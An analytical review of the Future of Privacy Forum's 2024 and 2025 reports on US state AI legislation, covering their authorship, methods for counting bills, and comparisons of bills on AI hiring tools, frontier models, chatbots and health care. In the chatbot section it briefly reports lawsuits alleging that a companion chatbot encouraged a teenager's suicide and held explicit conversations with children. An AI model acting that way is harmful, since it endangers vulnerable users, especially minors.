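# The Future of Privacy Forum's 2024 and 2025 reports on US state AI legislation, and Keir Lamont's part in them

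## Who wrote the reports and how they chose and counted bills

State legislatures have written most of the US law that deals specifically with artificial intelligence, and Congress has passed no general statute on it. Lawmakers in nearly every state now introduce AI bills, more than most companies or officials have time to read, so several organizations track the bills and publish reviews of each year's sessions. One is the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a non-profit in Washington, D.C., which has published two reports on the subject.

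*U.S. State AI Legislation*, by Rice, Francis and Lamont (September 2024), compares the wording of selected bills from 2023 and 2024. *The State of State AI*, by Gluck, Do and Rice (October 2025), counts 210 bills from the 2025 sessions and sorts them by type. The 2024 report contains almost no statistics, but the 2025 report draws many of its conclusions from them, so its rules for what to count matter much more.

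### The organization and the authors

FPF began with data privacy and now also works on AI. It brings companies together with academics, consumer advocates and civil society groups. Its chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, said in early 2025 that over 90% of its funding came from the private sector.

Tatiana Rice is the only person who wrote both reports. In 2024 she was deputy director for U.S. legislation, and her co-authors were Jordan Francis, a policy counsel, and Keir Lamont, who directed the U.S. legislation team. In 2025 her co-authors were Justine Gluck, a policy analyst, and Beth Do, a policy fellow. Lamont is not listed among the 2025 authors or in the acknowledgments, so there is no basis for crediting him with that report's findings.

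Lamont is a lawyer who worked mainly on consumer privacy law at FPF. Before FPF he worked at the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, and at Ohio State University's Program on Data and Governance. The Regulatory Transparency Project's *Keir Lamont* lists him as a senior counsel at FPF. By January 2025 he had become a senior director and was writing a newsletter on state technology policy, *The Patchwork Dispatch*.

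The Future of Privacy Forum's staff page for Lamont, *Keir Lamont*, now describes his post in the past tense but gives no leaving date. Rice probably took over from him between July and October. The Future of Privacy Forum's July preview, *2025 Trends in U.S. State AI Legislation* (2025), still lists her as "Director for U.S. AI Legislation", but by October she was Senior Director of U.S. Legislation, the post Lamont had held.

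### How a state bill becomes law

A legislator introduces a bill, and committees examine and amend it. If one chamber passes it, the other follows much the same process. If the second chamber changes the text, the first must agree to the changes. A bill that both chambers have passed in the same form is "enrolled" and goes to the governor, who can sign or veto it. Legislators can override a veto, usually with a two-thirds vote, but they rarely do.

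California's SB 7, which would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems to fire or discipline workers, went almost the whole way. The dates come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 7* (2025) and from a tracking service, GovBuddy's *Senate Bill No. 7*:

- December 2, 2024: Senator Jerry McNerney introduces the bill.
- March to September 2025: the two chambers amend it six times.
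- September 11 and 12: the Assembly passes it, then the Senate.
- September 17: the bill is enrolled.
- September 23: it reaches Governor Gavin Newsom.
- October 13: Newsom vetoes it.
- March 2, 2026: the legislature's record reads "Veto sustained."

An override would have needed 27 votes in the state Senate, according to its list of that year's vetoes (California Senate, 2025).

Vetoes like this are common enough to make a count of new laws inaccurate. Newsom vetoed 123 of the 917 bills that legislators sent him in 2025, or 13.4%, according to CalMatters, a California news outlet. He had a month after the session ended to decide on the last bills, according to another CalMatters article. Gluck and her co-authors published their review during that month, so they had to decide how to treat bills that were enrolled but not yet law.

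### An analyst that was also a convener

In 2023 several state lawmakers asked FPF to host discussions between legislators and outside experts, as Polonetsky recalled in *2025 May be the Year of AI Legislation* (2025). The discussions grew into the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group. By October 2024 the group had over 200 lawmakers from more than 45 states, according to a Future of Privacy Forum announcement (2024).

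Connecticut Senator James Maroney chaired its steering committee. The other members included Robert Rodriguez of Colorado, Giovanni Capriglione of Texas and Michelle Maldonado of Virginia. All four sponsored bills that feature prominently in one or both reports, including Rodriguez's Colorado AI Act, a broad 2024 law on AI used in important decisions about people. So FPF was reviewing bills by lawmakers whose meetings it hosted. Rice and colleagues disclosed that FPF had "directly engaged with state policymakers on numerous proposals" and had learned from doing so.

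Is FPF neutral, then? Polonetsky's case is that lawmakers set the group's agenda, and that FPF neither drafted bills nor pressed legislators toward any particular approach. The 2024 report gives him some support. Its authors set out industry and civil rights positions side by side on the most disputed definitions, and they sent the draft to reviewers with opposed interests:

- Evangelos Razis and Lev Sugarman of Workday, which sells software for managing employees
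- Meghan Pensyl of BSA, a software trade association
- Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports
- Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group
- Senator Maroney

FPF added that their names did not imply endorsement. The 2025 report names no outside reviewers.

Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, criticized FPF in a letter of April 7, 2025. FPF had accepted federal grants in 2024 that it linked to President Biden's executive order on AI. After President Trump rescinded the order, Cruz wrote, FPF retitled its press release about the grants and removed the references to equity. He also accused FPF of helping to develop AI bills in Virginia, Texas and Colorado, and of refusing to name the working group's members beyond its steering committee.

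The evidence for these charges is uneven. For the retitled press release, Cruz cited an archived copy with the old title and the live page with the new one, which is fairly conclusive. For FPF's influence on state bills, he cited a comment letter on a Connecticut bill and a blog post about Colorado's law. These show that FPF took part in the debate, which it had already acknowledged, but fall well short of showing that it wrote any of the legislation. Six weeks earlier, Polonetsky had denied any role in the Texas bill, saying Capriglione had worked on it with the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank. He also said the federal grants paid for other work.

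The Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group had its own legislative aims, and members said in an open letter that they were preparing draft model bills for 2025. A host can influence such bills without writing them, for instance by choosing which experts to invite.

Polonetsky cited the 90% figure to reassure critics who suspected government influence. Someone worried about industry influence could object to the same figure, because it means that the private sector, which these bills would regulate, pays for most of the organization that reviews them.

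This should matter little to a count of bills, because anyone can check the list against public records. It leaves more room for doubt about emphasis and labels, such as the 2025 report's use of "innovation safeguards" for sandboxes and liability defenses.

FPF withdrew from the working group on February 25, 2025. Polonetsky said it did so because misperceptions about the group could spread to FPF's wider mission. State lawmakers have since begun meeting at Princeton University in a new State AI Policy Forum. In *State lawmakers convene to tackle AI policy challenges*, Pluribus News presented the forum as a fresh start. Legislators again choose the topics. The host, Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, promised "understanding rather than advocacy" in *The State AI Policy Forum*.

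### Which bills went in

The 2024 report reviews what it calls "key bills" and lists them in a supplement, but it gives no total and no rule for what made a bill key. That is fine for comparing texts, since a few influential bills are more informative than a hundred that never advanced. It is a weaker basis for the report's claim that the most common approach was to regulate AI in consequential decisions, such as those about someone's job, housing or credit. A footnote gives the nearest thing to a count: at least seven proposals in 2024 used the term "high-risk artificial intelligence system," and at least ten used "automated decision tool" or something close to it. The claim may well be right, since the authors knew the bills at first hand, but those numbers don't show what share of bills took this approach.

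For 2025, Gluck and colleagues set a rule. They counted bills that could directly or indirectly affect how private companies develop or use AI, and found 210 in 42 states. They left out:

- bills that mention AI only in passing
- changes to criminal statutes
- bills on elections, housing, agriculture, workforce development and public education

They kept bills on government agencies' own use of AI if these were likely to impose requirements on vendors.

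Other trackers counted many more bills. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which serves legislators in every state, listed 1,033 AI bills for 2025. The Transparency Coalition (2025) counted nearly 600 bills in 45 states and 73 signed laws in 27 states by late October. Much of the gap comes from which subjects each tracker includes. Criminal uses of AI account for 8.8% of the bills on NCSL's list and elections for 4.5%, and FPF excludes both. Readers therefore can't use FPF's list of 210 bills to find out whether a state has acted on election deepfakes.

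The narrow rule may also have removed some relevant bills. In a separate supplement, Gluck and colleagues sorted NCSL's list and found 295 bills that placed obligations on industry, compared with about 160 on their own list. Some of the difference presumably comes from fields they had excluded, such as housing, where a bill can still bind companies. The two groups they sorted the bills into add up to 980, which is 53 short of the stated total.

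Lamont had warned about large bill totals before the 2025 sessions began. In an interview with Hendrix in *What to Watch on US State Tech Policy in 2025*, published on January 5, 2025, he said that "we often throw around numbers like 700 AI bills." Such a figure groups decades-old decision software with the newest large models, and he wanted people to look at the specific risks and rules instead. On January 10, the chief executive of his organization opened an article with the figure of more than 700 bills.

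### What became of the 20 "enacted" bills

Gluck and colleagues wrote that around 9% of the bills they tracked "were enacted," or 20 bills according to their conclusion. Governors had signed 11 of these. The other nine, eight in California and one in New York, were enrolled but not yet signed. They explain in an endnote that "enacted" covers both groups. The web version, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI*, has the clearer phrase "enrolled or enacted," at least in its section on uses of AI.

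Most of the nine did become law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Enacted AI Legislation* (2026), a later list, includes six of them.

| Bill | Subject | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 243 | Companion chatbots | Law |
| California SB 53 | Frontier models | Law |
| California AB 853 | Origin data for AI-generated content | Law |
| California AB 489 | AI posing as a licensed health professional | Law |
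| California AB 316 | Legal defenses when AI causes harm | Law |
| New York S 6453 (RAISE Act) | Frontier models | Law, listed as A 9449 |
| California SB 7 | Automated decisions at work | Vetoed |
| California AB 1064 | Chatbots and children | Almost certainly vetoed |
| California SB 11 | Warnings about digital replicas | Almost certainly vetoed |

Newsom clearly vetoed SB 7. Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025) reports that he shared the sponsor's concerns but found the rules too broad. The evidence that he vetoed AB 1064 and SB 11 is less direct. Mealey's *California Governor Vetoes 1 Chatbot Safety Measure* (2025) reports that he vetoed a chatbot bill stricter than the one he signed, which fits AB 1064. SB 11 is missing from FPF's later list, and a veto is by far the most likely explanation, because an enrolled bill in California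 becomes law unless the governor vetoes it.

That leaves 17 laws. The denominator needs a second look too. The 20 exclude measures that deal only with government use of AI, while the 210 include them, so the published rate divides one kind of bill by a broader kind. According to the supplement, 76.2% of the 210 bills placed obligations on industry, which makes 160. Here is how the rate moves:

| Bills counted as successes | Share of all 210 | Share of the 160 with industry obligations |
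| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 signed at publication | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| 20 enrolled or signed | 9.5% | 12.5% |
| 17 that became law | 8.1% | 10.6% |

The best single figure is probably 10.6%, because it uses final outcomes and counts the same kind of bill in the numerator and denominator. It is close to the published "around 9%" only because the two problems partly offset each other. Most bills failed whichever figure is used.

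FPF's later list also has 20 state measures for 2025, but it keeps only 17 from the earlier list and adds three: a New Hampshire law on chatbots and children, a Delaware resolution on testing AI agents, and a Utah law that extends an earlier one. The October rules explicitly excluded laws like Utah's. The authors discussed Delaware's resolution but left it out of their total without saying why.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* counts 27 pieces of enacted legislation from 2023 to 2025, excluding one federal law. Its full list has 30 entries, and the two numbers agree only if three amending laws are counted together with the statutes they amend.

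### Checking the report against its supplement

In the introduction to the 2025 report, after giving the 9% rate, Gluck and colleagues wrote that most of the enacted bills concerned government use of AI or state investment. This cannot be right as written, because the endnote excludes laws that deal only with government use, and the 20 bills in the supplement are all aimed at industry.

The most likely explanation is that FPF combined two sets of laws. A chart of sponsors' parties in the supplement includes government-use laws and shows Republicans sponsoring 40.5% of the enacted bills. Only six of the 20 listed bills (30%) have Republican sponsors, and a share of 40.5% requires a total such as 37 or 42. FPF may have had that many laws in its wider set. If so, the claim about government use could be true, and the matching rate would be nearer 20% than 9%. FPF may instead have counted some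 laws more than once.

Double counting certainly seems to have happened elsewhere, in the chart of all bills by category. Its smallest slice is 0.4%, but one bill out of 210 would be 0.5%. The percentages fit a total of 239, so some bills probably were counted in two categories, although the authors said they classified each bill by its primary focus. Task forces make up 7.5% of the same chart, even though the introduction lists bills that set up task forces among those left out.

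Some enacted bills are also counted more than once. The authors sorted them into three approaches: rules for particular uses of AI, rules for particular technologies, and rules on liability. Their endnotes list nine, ten and eight enacted bills under these approaches, a total of 27 listings for 20 bills. Utah's HB 452, on mental health chatbots, appears under all three. The success rates for each approach (15%, 24% and 26%) therefore overlap, so they can't be added together and the gaps between them don't show much. Removing the vetoed bills, SB 7, SB 11 and AB 1064, leaves eight laws under each approach, which lowers the rates for uses and technologies but not the one for liability.

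The July preview's counts were also inconsistent. Its heading gave 22 enacted pieces of legislation, while the text and table gave 16 laws and two bills awaiting signature. Six of those 16 were government-use laws that the October total leaves out. The named list of 20 bills is the safest place to start when using FPF's numbers, since readers can look up each bill. The category percentages give a rough sense of proportion.

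## Comparing bill texts: the 2024 report on AI in consequential decisions

Rice and colleagues devoted most of the 2024 report to the approach they judged most common, which they called "governance of AI in consequential decisions." These bills do not regulate most other uses of AI, and their main aim is to prevent discrimination.

Three bills supply most of the examples, and only one became law:

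- **Colorado SB 24-205**, the Colorado AI Act, which the governor approved on May 17, 2024. Its main duties were to start on February 1, 2026, though legislators later delayed and revised it.
- **California AB 2930**, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, which passed the Assembly but never came to a final vote in the Senate.
- **Connecticut SB 2**, Senator Maroney's bill, which passed the Senate on April 24, 2024. The last action in LegiScan's *CT SB00002* (2024) is its place on the House calendar the next day.

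A hypothetical case shows how the texts differ. An employer with 300 staff buys a hiring tool that ranks 200 applicants. A manager interviews the top 20, and nobody reads the other 180 applications.

### Which decisions and systems count

Most of the bills define AI much as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development does, as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. Rice and colleagues found that almost every bill covers the same eight fields: education, employment, housing, financial services, essential government services, health care, insurance and legal services. A decision in these fields counts as consequential only if it has a legal or similarly significant effect, a phrase that lawmakers adapted from European privacy law. Losing the chance of an interview would very likely qualify.

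Lawmakers disagreed about advertising. Some wanted to cover systems that determine who sees a job or housing ad, while others limited their bills to formal decisions.

The August 15 amendments to the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2930* (2024) cut its list down to employment. Rice and colleagues still describe the earlier, much longer list, which included utilities, criminal sentencing, adoption and voting. They cite the August 15 text elsewhere in the report, so they probably wrote the passage on scope from an earlier version and didn't update it.

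The bill had also died by the time of the September report, which still calls it "proposed." Bloomberg Law's *AI Anti-Discrimination Job Bill Dropped by California Lawmakers* (2024) reports that it went to the inactive file about 15 minutes before the legislature adjourned on August 31.

Rice and colleagues list calculators, spreadsheets and spell-checkers among the tools that bills commonly exclude. That exclusion has almost no effect in Colorado, because the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) exempts these tools unless they make a consequential decision or are a substantial factor in one, and the Act doesn't cover tools that do neither anyway. Its exception for systems that perform "a narrow procedural task" has more effect, although a tool that ranks people for a job probably wouldn't qualify.

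### How large a part the AI must play

Lawmakers found this the hardest part of the definition to settle. Rice and colleagues identify three wordings, which run from broad to narrow:

| The AI's role | Where the wording appeared | Does it catch the hiring tool? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Facilitating" a decision | Early draft privacy rules in California, later narrowed to "substantially facilitate" | Yes |
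| "Substantial factor" | Connecticut SB 2, the Colorado AI Act, AB 2930 | Yes |
| "Controlling factor" | California AB 331 (2023), which left it undefined | Arguable |

Colorado defines a substantial factor as one that is generated by an AI system, assists in making the decision, and is capable of altering the outcome. The ranking meets all three conditions, and the applicant in 21st place missed an interview because of it.

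Under a "controlling factor" standard, the employer would argue that the manager was in control and chose to stop at 20. The applicant would answer that no human looked at their file. The employer would have a much better argument if the manager had skimmed all 200 applications with the ranking alongside, but the tool would still be a "substantial factor".

Industry representatives objected that "facilitating" could cover calculators, Excel and scheduling software. In the example, it might well cover the program that books the 20 interviews. Civil rights groups objected to "controlling factor" because a company could escape the law by having a person rubber-stamp the output. Scherer (2024) made this argument to Connecticut legislators in February, in *Testimony of the Center for Democracy & Technology on Senate Bill 2*. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence*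 (2024), filed on April 23, still used the narrow term "controlling factor." "Substantial factor" had replaced it by the time the Future of Privacy Forum (2024) summarized the bill later that week.

Industry still found the compromise unclear, understandably, because whether an output can alter an outcome depends on how a customer uses it, and a software company often can't see that. Civil society groups still thought the compromise protected too little. Their worry has some basis, since the employer makes the first judgment about whether its own tool is covered.

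New York City's Local Law 144, from 2021, offers some evidence on this. It covers hiring tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Rice and colleagues cite *Null Compliance* (2024), in which Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found that 18 (4.6%) had posted audit reports and 13 (3.3%) had posted transparency notices.

An employer with no posted audit may be ignoring the law, may have concluded that its tool doesn't "substantially assist" anyone, or may not use such a tool at all. An outsider can't tell which from what employers post, so these very low numbers don't mean that 95% of the employers broke the law. Nor can the numbers be used to judge whether another threshold would work better, since every employer in the study faced the same one.

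### A ban or a duty of care

Suppose 120 of the 200 applicants are men and 80 are women, and the top 20 contains 15 men and five women. The tool has passed 12.5% of the men and 6.25% of the women, so the women's rate is half the men's. Under the "four-fifths" rule of thumb in employment law, a rate below 80% of the men's is a warning sign.

Lawyers call this disparate impact: a practice that looks neutral but hurts one protected group more than another. It isn't automatically illegal, because an employer can defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business. With only 20 interviews, the gap could also be due to chance.

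Rice and colleagues describe two ways to legislate against discrimination by AI systems. A flat ban makes the discriminatory result itself the violation, however careful the company was. A duty of care requires the company to take reasonable steps against risks that it knows of or could foresee. Colorado chose a duty of care and added a rebuttable presumption. If a company has completed the assessments, given the notices and met the Act's other requirements, a court assumes that it took reasonable care unless the attorney general proves otherwise. Connecticut's bill took the same approach.

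Industry generally preferred the duty of care. Consumer advocates worried that it departs from civil rights standards, and they had a point, because good procedures alone are not a defense to a disparate impact claim.

California's AB 2930 would have barred an employer from using a tool only if an impact assessment found a reasonable risk of discrimination, and only until someone had mitigated the risk. Rice and colleagues explain these limits, although they also call California's model a "blanket prohibition." AB 331 and earlier drafts of AB 2930 had a broader ban. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Trends in U.S. State AI Legislation*, a preview of the report, still described the broader ban on deployers, and so did the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Legislative Update and Possible Authorization for CPPA's Positions on Pending Legislation* (2024) in July. But the California Senate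 Judiciary Committee's *Automated decision tools* (2024), an analysis of the June 24 text, already described the narrower rule.

Under the narrower rule, a company's own assessment triggers the ban, so a careless or generous assessment lets the tool stay in use.

Google also objected to how an earlier version of Bauer-Kahan's AB 2930 defined discrimination. Under that definition, a tool was discriminatory if it "contributes to unjustified" differences in treatment or impact. Google asked for "results in" and "unlawful," so that software would face the same standard as human decision-makers. The bill adopted "unlawful" but kept "contributes to." Colorado's Act uses both of Google's preferred terms. Connecticut's April 23 text was broader, covering any system that "materially increases the risk" of unjustified treatment.

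These seem to be more than the "small differences" Rice and colleagues call them. If the word is "unlawful," the women in the example have to show that the gap breaks existing civil rights law. "Unjustified" might cover a gap that existing law permits, though nobody knew how courts would read it.

The amendments won over several consumer groups, but AB 2930 also had opponents outside business. The committee's July list of opponents includes ACLU California Action and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, alongside Google and the California Bankers Association.

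### What each party must do, and what the applicant can demand

Most of the bills divide duties between developers and deployers because the two know different things. The company that built a hiring tool knows what data it used for training, while the employer using the tool knows who applied and what the manager did with the tool's ranking. The developer therefore has to test and document the tool, and the employer has to notify people and monitor the results.

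Rice and colleagues distinguish impact assessments from audits, two terms people often confuse. An audit measures something specific, such as the pass rates above. An impact assessment is a written judgment about the tool's purpose, risks and safeguards, and it may draw on an audit. They also warn that auditors have no agreed standards, and note that critics considered the statistics required in New York potentially unreliable.

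Here is how the invented case comes out under the Colorado Act as passed and AB 2930 as of August 15:

| | Colorado AI Act | AB 2930 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Give the employer documentation on training data, testing and known risks; publish a summary; tell the attorney general within 90 days of learning that the tool has probably discriminated | Assess the tool before offering it and every year after; share the results; withhold the tool while a reasonable risk of discrimination remains |
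| Employer | Run a risk management program; assess the tool every year; report any discrimination it discovers within 90 days | Run a governance program with a named employee in charge; assess the tool, unless it uses an unmodified tool as intended and the developer has assessed and documented it |
| Applicants, before the ranking | Notice and a plain description of the tool | Notice, including what the tool measures and how; in some cases, a way to avoid the tool |
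| Rejected applicants | Reasons, correction of wrong data, and an appeal | An explanation and correction of wrong data |

Both bills put fewer duties on smaller employers. Colorado's Act exempts those with fewer than 50 full-time employees from several duties if they don't train the system on their own data and meet some other conditions. AB 2930 set the threshold at 55 employees, but it didn't exempt a small firm from assessments and governance programs if the firm's tools had affected more than 999 people in the previous year. Some lawmakers opposed any such exemption because, in their view, civil rights laws don't excuse small businesses.

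Most bills offered either an opt-out or an appeal, and the choice matters a good deal to a rejected job applicant. Suppose a hiring tool misread her employment dates and marked her down for a gap that didn't exist. In Colorado, the employer must tell her the main reasons for the rejection, how much the tool contributed to it, and what kind of data the tool used and where it came from. She can correct the dates and appeal, and a human must review the decision if that is technically feasible. The employer doesn't have to offer an appeal if it would not be in her best interest, for instance because delay would endanger her life, but that exception would rarely apply to hiring.

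Under AB 2930 she could also have learned the main factors and corrected the dates, but she could not have appealed. She could ask to avoid the tool only before the ranking, when she couldn't have known it would misread her application. Even then, the employer had to offer an alternative only if this was feasible and the decision was based "solely" on the tool's output. She could argue that it was, because 180 applications went unread. If a manager had glanced at each one, the employer might have been able to refuse her request.

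An appeal looks more useful to most people, because they can wait to see whether anything went wrong, but an opt-out is more useful to someone who already has reason to distrust the tool, such as an applicant whose disability affects how the tool scores their video interview.

### Who can enforce the rules

A person affected by an AI decision couldn't sue under either the Colorado AI Act or the August version of California's AB 2930. Colorado's attorney general has exclusive power to enforce the Act, and AB 2930 left civil actions to California's Civil Rights Department, with a penalty of $25,000 for each violation involving discrimination. Rice and colleagues found that most bills relied on the attorney general alone.

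Consumer and civil rights groups wanted private lawsuits, arguing that people need to be able to hold companies accountable themselves. Industry feared excessive litigation. As a compromise, some proposals allowed lawsuits only after a company had time to fix the problem, only with proof of injury, or only for a set period.

The applicant would keep her rights under existing law because Colorado's Act does not affect other legal claims. The Act's presumption of reasonable care applies only when the attorney general sues, so an employer that had completed all the required paperwork could still lose an ordinary discrimination case.

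Companies also had ways to escape liability after a violation, but the report's summary of them contains a mistake. Rice and colleagues write that Colorado and Connecticut give developers an affirmative defense if they cure a violation within 30 days, provide notice and evidence, and follow a recognized risk management framework. Colorado's text has no 30-day limit, and it protects deployers as well as developers. It also requires the company to have found the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review. The 30-day limit may come from the Connecticut bill. This is a good reason to check the statute itself when using the report for compliance work.

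### Bills aimed at particular technologies

The report's last few pages cover bills that regulate a type of AI, whatever decision it is used for. Several dealt with generative AI and mostly required disclosure. Rice and colleagues summarize Utah's SB 149, enacted in 2024, as requiring businesses to disclose that a consumer is dealing with generative AI and not a person. Two California bills were awaiting the governor's decision. SB 942 would make providers offer a free tool for checking whether their system had created or altered content, and AB 2013 would make developers publish documentation about their training data. Governor Newsom signed both in September 2024.

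He vetoed the third pending bill, SB 1047, on September 29. The bill concerned frontier models and was by far the most controversial of the three. It would have required developers to certify to the state that they had a written safety and security protocol and could carry out a "full shutdown" of the model if necessary.

The bill used computing power to decide which models to cover. It set the threshold at 10^26 total calculations in training, matching a reporting threshold in President Biden's executive order on AI. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold ten times lower, 10^25. Supporters of such thresholds argue that more complex models may be inherently more dangerous. Critics replied that computing power is a poor measure of risk, and that lawmakers were focusing on speculative dangers while systems already in use discriminated against people.

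The open-source dispute was about who is responsible for a model after its developer releases it for others to modify. If the original developer remains responsible for what others build with it, it may decide not to release the model, and small companies and researchers would lose access. Late amendments addressed part of this problem by excluding models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further for a particular purpose) with less than $10 million of computing power.

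In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialized ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions. The second objection is close to the reasoning behind the consequential-decision bills. California legislators returned to frontier models the next year with SB 53.

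### Were the states moving toward one framework?

Rice and colleagues end by describing "a collaborative push for an interoperable framework," meaning rules similar enough for a company to comply with several states' laws at once. The Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Unveils Report on Emerging Trends in U.S. State AI Regulation* repeats the claim in almost the same words.

There is decent evidence that the bills share a vocabulary. They define AI in similar terms, separate developers from deployers, and cover only decisions with significant effects. Colorado took the term "substantial factor" from Connecticut within weeks, and AB 2930 used it too. Maroney and Colorado's Rodriguez also collaborated as members of the working group that FPF hosted. Colorado's Act accepts an impact assessment done for another law if it is reasonably similar in scope and effect.

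The evidence for shared rules is much weaker, and most of it comes from the report's own comparisons. The bills differ on when a company must stop using a tool, on whether people can opt out or appeal, and on who enforces the law. Rice and colleagues say that no wording for the AI's role had satisfied both industry and advocates. In September 2024, Colorado was the only one of the three states with a statute, so the other two had none for it to be interoperable with.

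"Push" therefore fairly describes what a group of lawmakers wanted, but only one enacted law and two failed bills supported it as a description of where state law was heading. If AB 2930 had passed in its August form, an employer hiring in both Denver and Los Angeles could have reused much of its risk assessment, but it would have needed different notices in each city, and only the Denver applicants could have appealed.

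## Finding the trend: what the 2025 report says about each type of bill

In 2024, FPF described a push toward a shared framework for AI in important decisions. A year later, Gluck and colleagues concluded that lawmakers had "moved away from sweeping frameworks" and toward narrower rules based on transparency.

The evidence that the new laws were narrower is very strong. The evidence on transparency is weaker, because many of the 2025 laws ban something or set rules for how companies act, and companies couldn't comply with them by giving notice alone.

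### The four categories

Gluck and colleagues sorted bills by what lawmakers were trying to control:

| Category | What the bills regulate | Share of bills with industry obligations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use or context | AI used for a particular purpose, such as hiring or therapy | 41.9% |
| Technology | A type of AI, such as chatbots or frontier models | 29.4% |
| Liability and accountability | Who is legally responsible for AI, and what protects them | 23.8% |
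| Government use and strategy | Public agencies' own AI, with indirect effects on vendors | Not included |

Most of the remaining 5% are comprehensive bills that cover several of these at once. Government bills made up roughly 30% of all 210.

None of these shares measures how common disclosure rules were, because Gluck and colleagues put general "transparency" bills under liability and accountability, chatbot notices under technology, and notices to patients under use.

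The 2025 report counts eight "enacted laws and regulations" that require companies to tell people about AI. But one of the eight, California's SB 7, was vetoed, and another is a set of draft rules in New Jersey. The list also omits California's SB 243, which has some of the most detailed notice rules of the year. Based on FPF's descriptions, at least six of the 17 bills that became law require a notice to consumers or patients, though one of those six, Utah's SB 226, narrows an older notice requirement.

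A notice is also a fairly weak protection. Gluck and colleagues compare the new rules to privacy notices, which critics have long said put too much burden on consumers. Supporters answer that people can't use their rights under civil rights or consumer law if they don't know AI was involved.

### High-risk AI

No state passed a new stand-alone law like Colorado's in 2025, and Colorado delayed its own by five months. Bills on high-risk AI and automated decisions still made up about 11% of the 210 bills, more than any other type aimed at industry. Nineteen of them never got past introduction, and five passed at least one chamber. Of those five, only Virginia's HB 2094 reached a governor, and Glenn Youngkin vetoed it.

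So the change was in which bills passed. FPF's reports can't show whether legislators also introduced fewer broad bills, because the 2024 report has no comparable count. In *State Technology Policy Report 2025*, an annual review from New York University, Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues (2025) found that legislators had introduced dozens of comprehensive bills on algorithmic discrimination and that every one failed.

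Senator Maroney's 2025 version of Connecticut's SB 2 began as a broad framework, but the Senate passed a much weaker text focused on transparency, and the House never voted on it. FPF's supplement still lists impact assessments and appeals among the bill's requirements, so it probably describes the earlier text.

Industry and free-market groups argued that broad laws would stifle innovation, and some critics likened them to the European Union's AI Act. Civil society groups replied that the similarities were superficial. Brennen and colleagues think the Trump administration's opposition to diversity programs also helped turn legislators away from bills about discrimination.

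Some of the same duties became law through privacy statutes and rules. Connecticut's SB 1295 amended the state's data privacy law to require impact assessments for automated decisions and to let people have those decisions reviewed. California's privacy agency wrote rules that require notices and risk assessments and give people rights to access information, opt out and appeal. AB 2930 would not have included a right to appeal.

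For paperwork and individual rights, much of the retreat was only a change of form. But the Colorado model's general duty to prevent discrimination did stall. Virginia's bill would have required reasonable care against discrimination, while Gluck and colleagues mention no such general duty in either the Connecticut amendment or the California rules. The privacy route also works only in states that already have a privacy law to amend, and Brennen and colleagues found that no state passed a new comprehensive one in 2025.

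### Chatbots

Seven chatbot bills passed at least one chamber in 2025. Five were enrolled and four became law, compared with none in 2024. Here is what the four require:

| | Utah HB 452 | Maine LD 1727 | New York S-3008C | California SB 243 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Covers | Mental health chatbots | Chatbots used in commerce | AI companions | Companion chatbots |
| When to disclose | Before use, and whenever the user asks | If a reasonable consumer might think it is a person | At the start, though no more than once a day, and every three hours | If a reasonable person would be misled; always for known minors |
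| Self-harm | No direct duty, but a safeguard policy supports an affirmative defense | No rule | Protocol to detect it and refer users to crisis services | Published protocol to prevent harmful content and refer users to crisis services |
| Minors | No separate rules | No separate rules | No separate rules | Break reminders every three hours; measures against sexual content |

The New York details come from the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) and Counsel Stack's *Notifications* (2026), and the California details come from LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025). The Utah law sometimes appears in the FPF report as SB 452.

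If an adult in New York talks to a companion chatbot for four hours, the operator must give a notice that it is software at the start and again after three hours, even if the user already knows. In California, the operator may not have to give any notice if the chatbot wouldn't mislead a reasonable person. A 15-year-old in California would get both a notice and a reminder to take a break, but only if the operator knows that the user is a minor, which gives operators little reason to find out.

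Enforcement differs too. New York's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day, according to Mitrani in *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. Under California's SB 243, an injured person can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. SB 243 covers far less than the Colorado AI Act but gives the people it protects a stronger remedy. However, legislators removed SB 243's requirement for regular independent audits after the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed the bill in July.

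Gluck and colleagues link this activity to recent lawsuits. A mother in Florida sued Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, for negligence and wrongful death after her teenage son took his own life, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged him. Two parents in Texas sued the same company over inappropriate and explicit conversations with their children. The attorneys general of Utah and Florida brought cases against Snapchat over its MyAI chatbot.

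These plaintiffs all relied on existing law, including negligence and consumer protection. The new statutes mainly add specific duties, so a plaintiff in California can point to a missing crisis protocol without having to persuade a court that a careful company would have had one.

### Health care

Four of the new laws deal directly with AI in health care, and they fit the "transparency" description poorly. Nevada's AB 406 bars companies from offering AI as mental health care. California's AB 489 stops AI systems from implying that they hold a health care license. Texas's SB 1188 requires practitioners to tell patients about AI, but also to review what the AI produces.

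Illinois's HB 1806 is the report's main example. Licensed therapists can use AI only for defined kinds of "supplementary support," and in some cases they need the client's consent. They can't let it make independent therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy. The law also bans offering AI therapy without a licensed professional, even if the company clearly labels the service.

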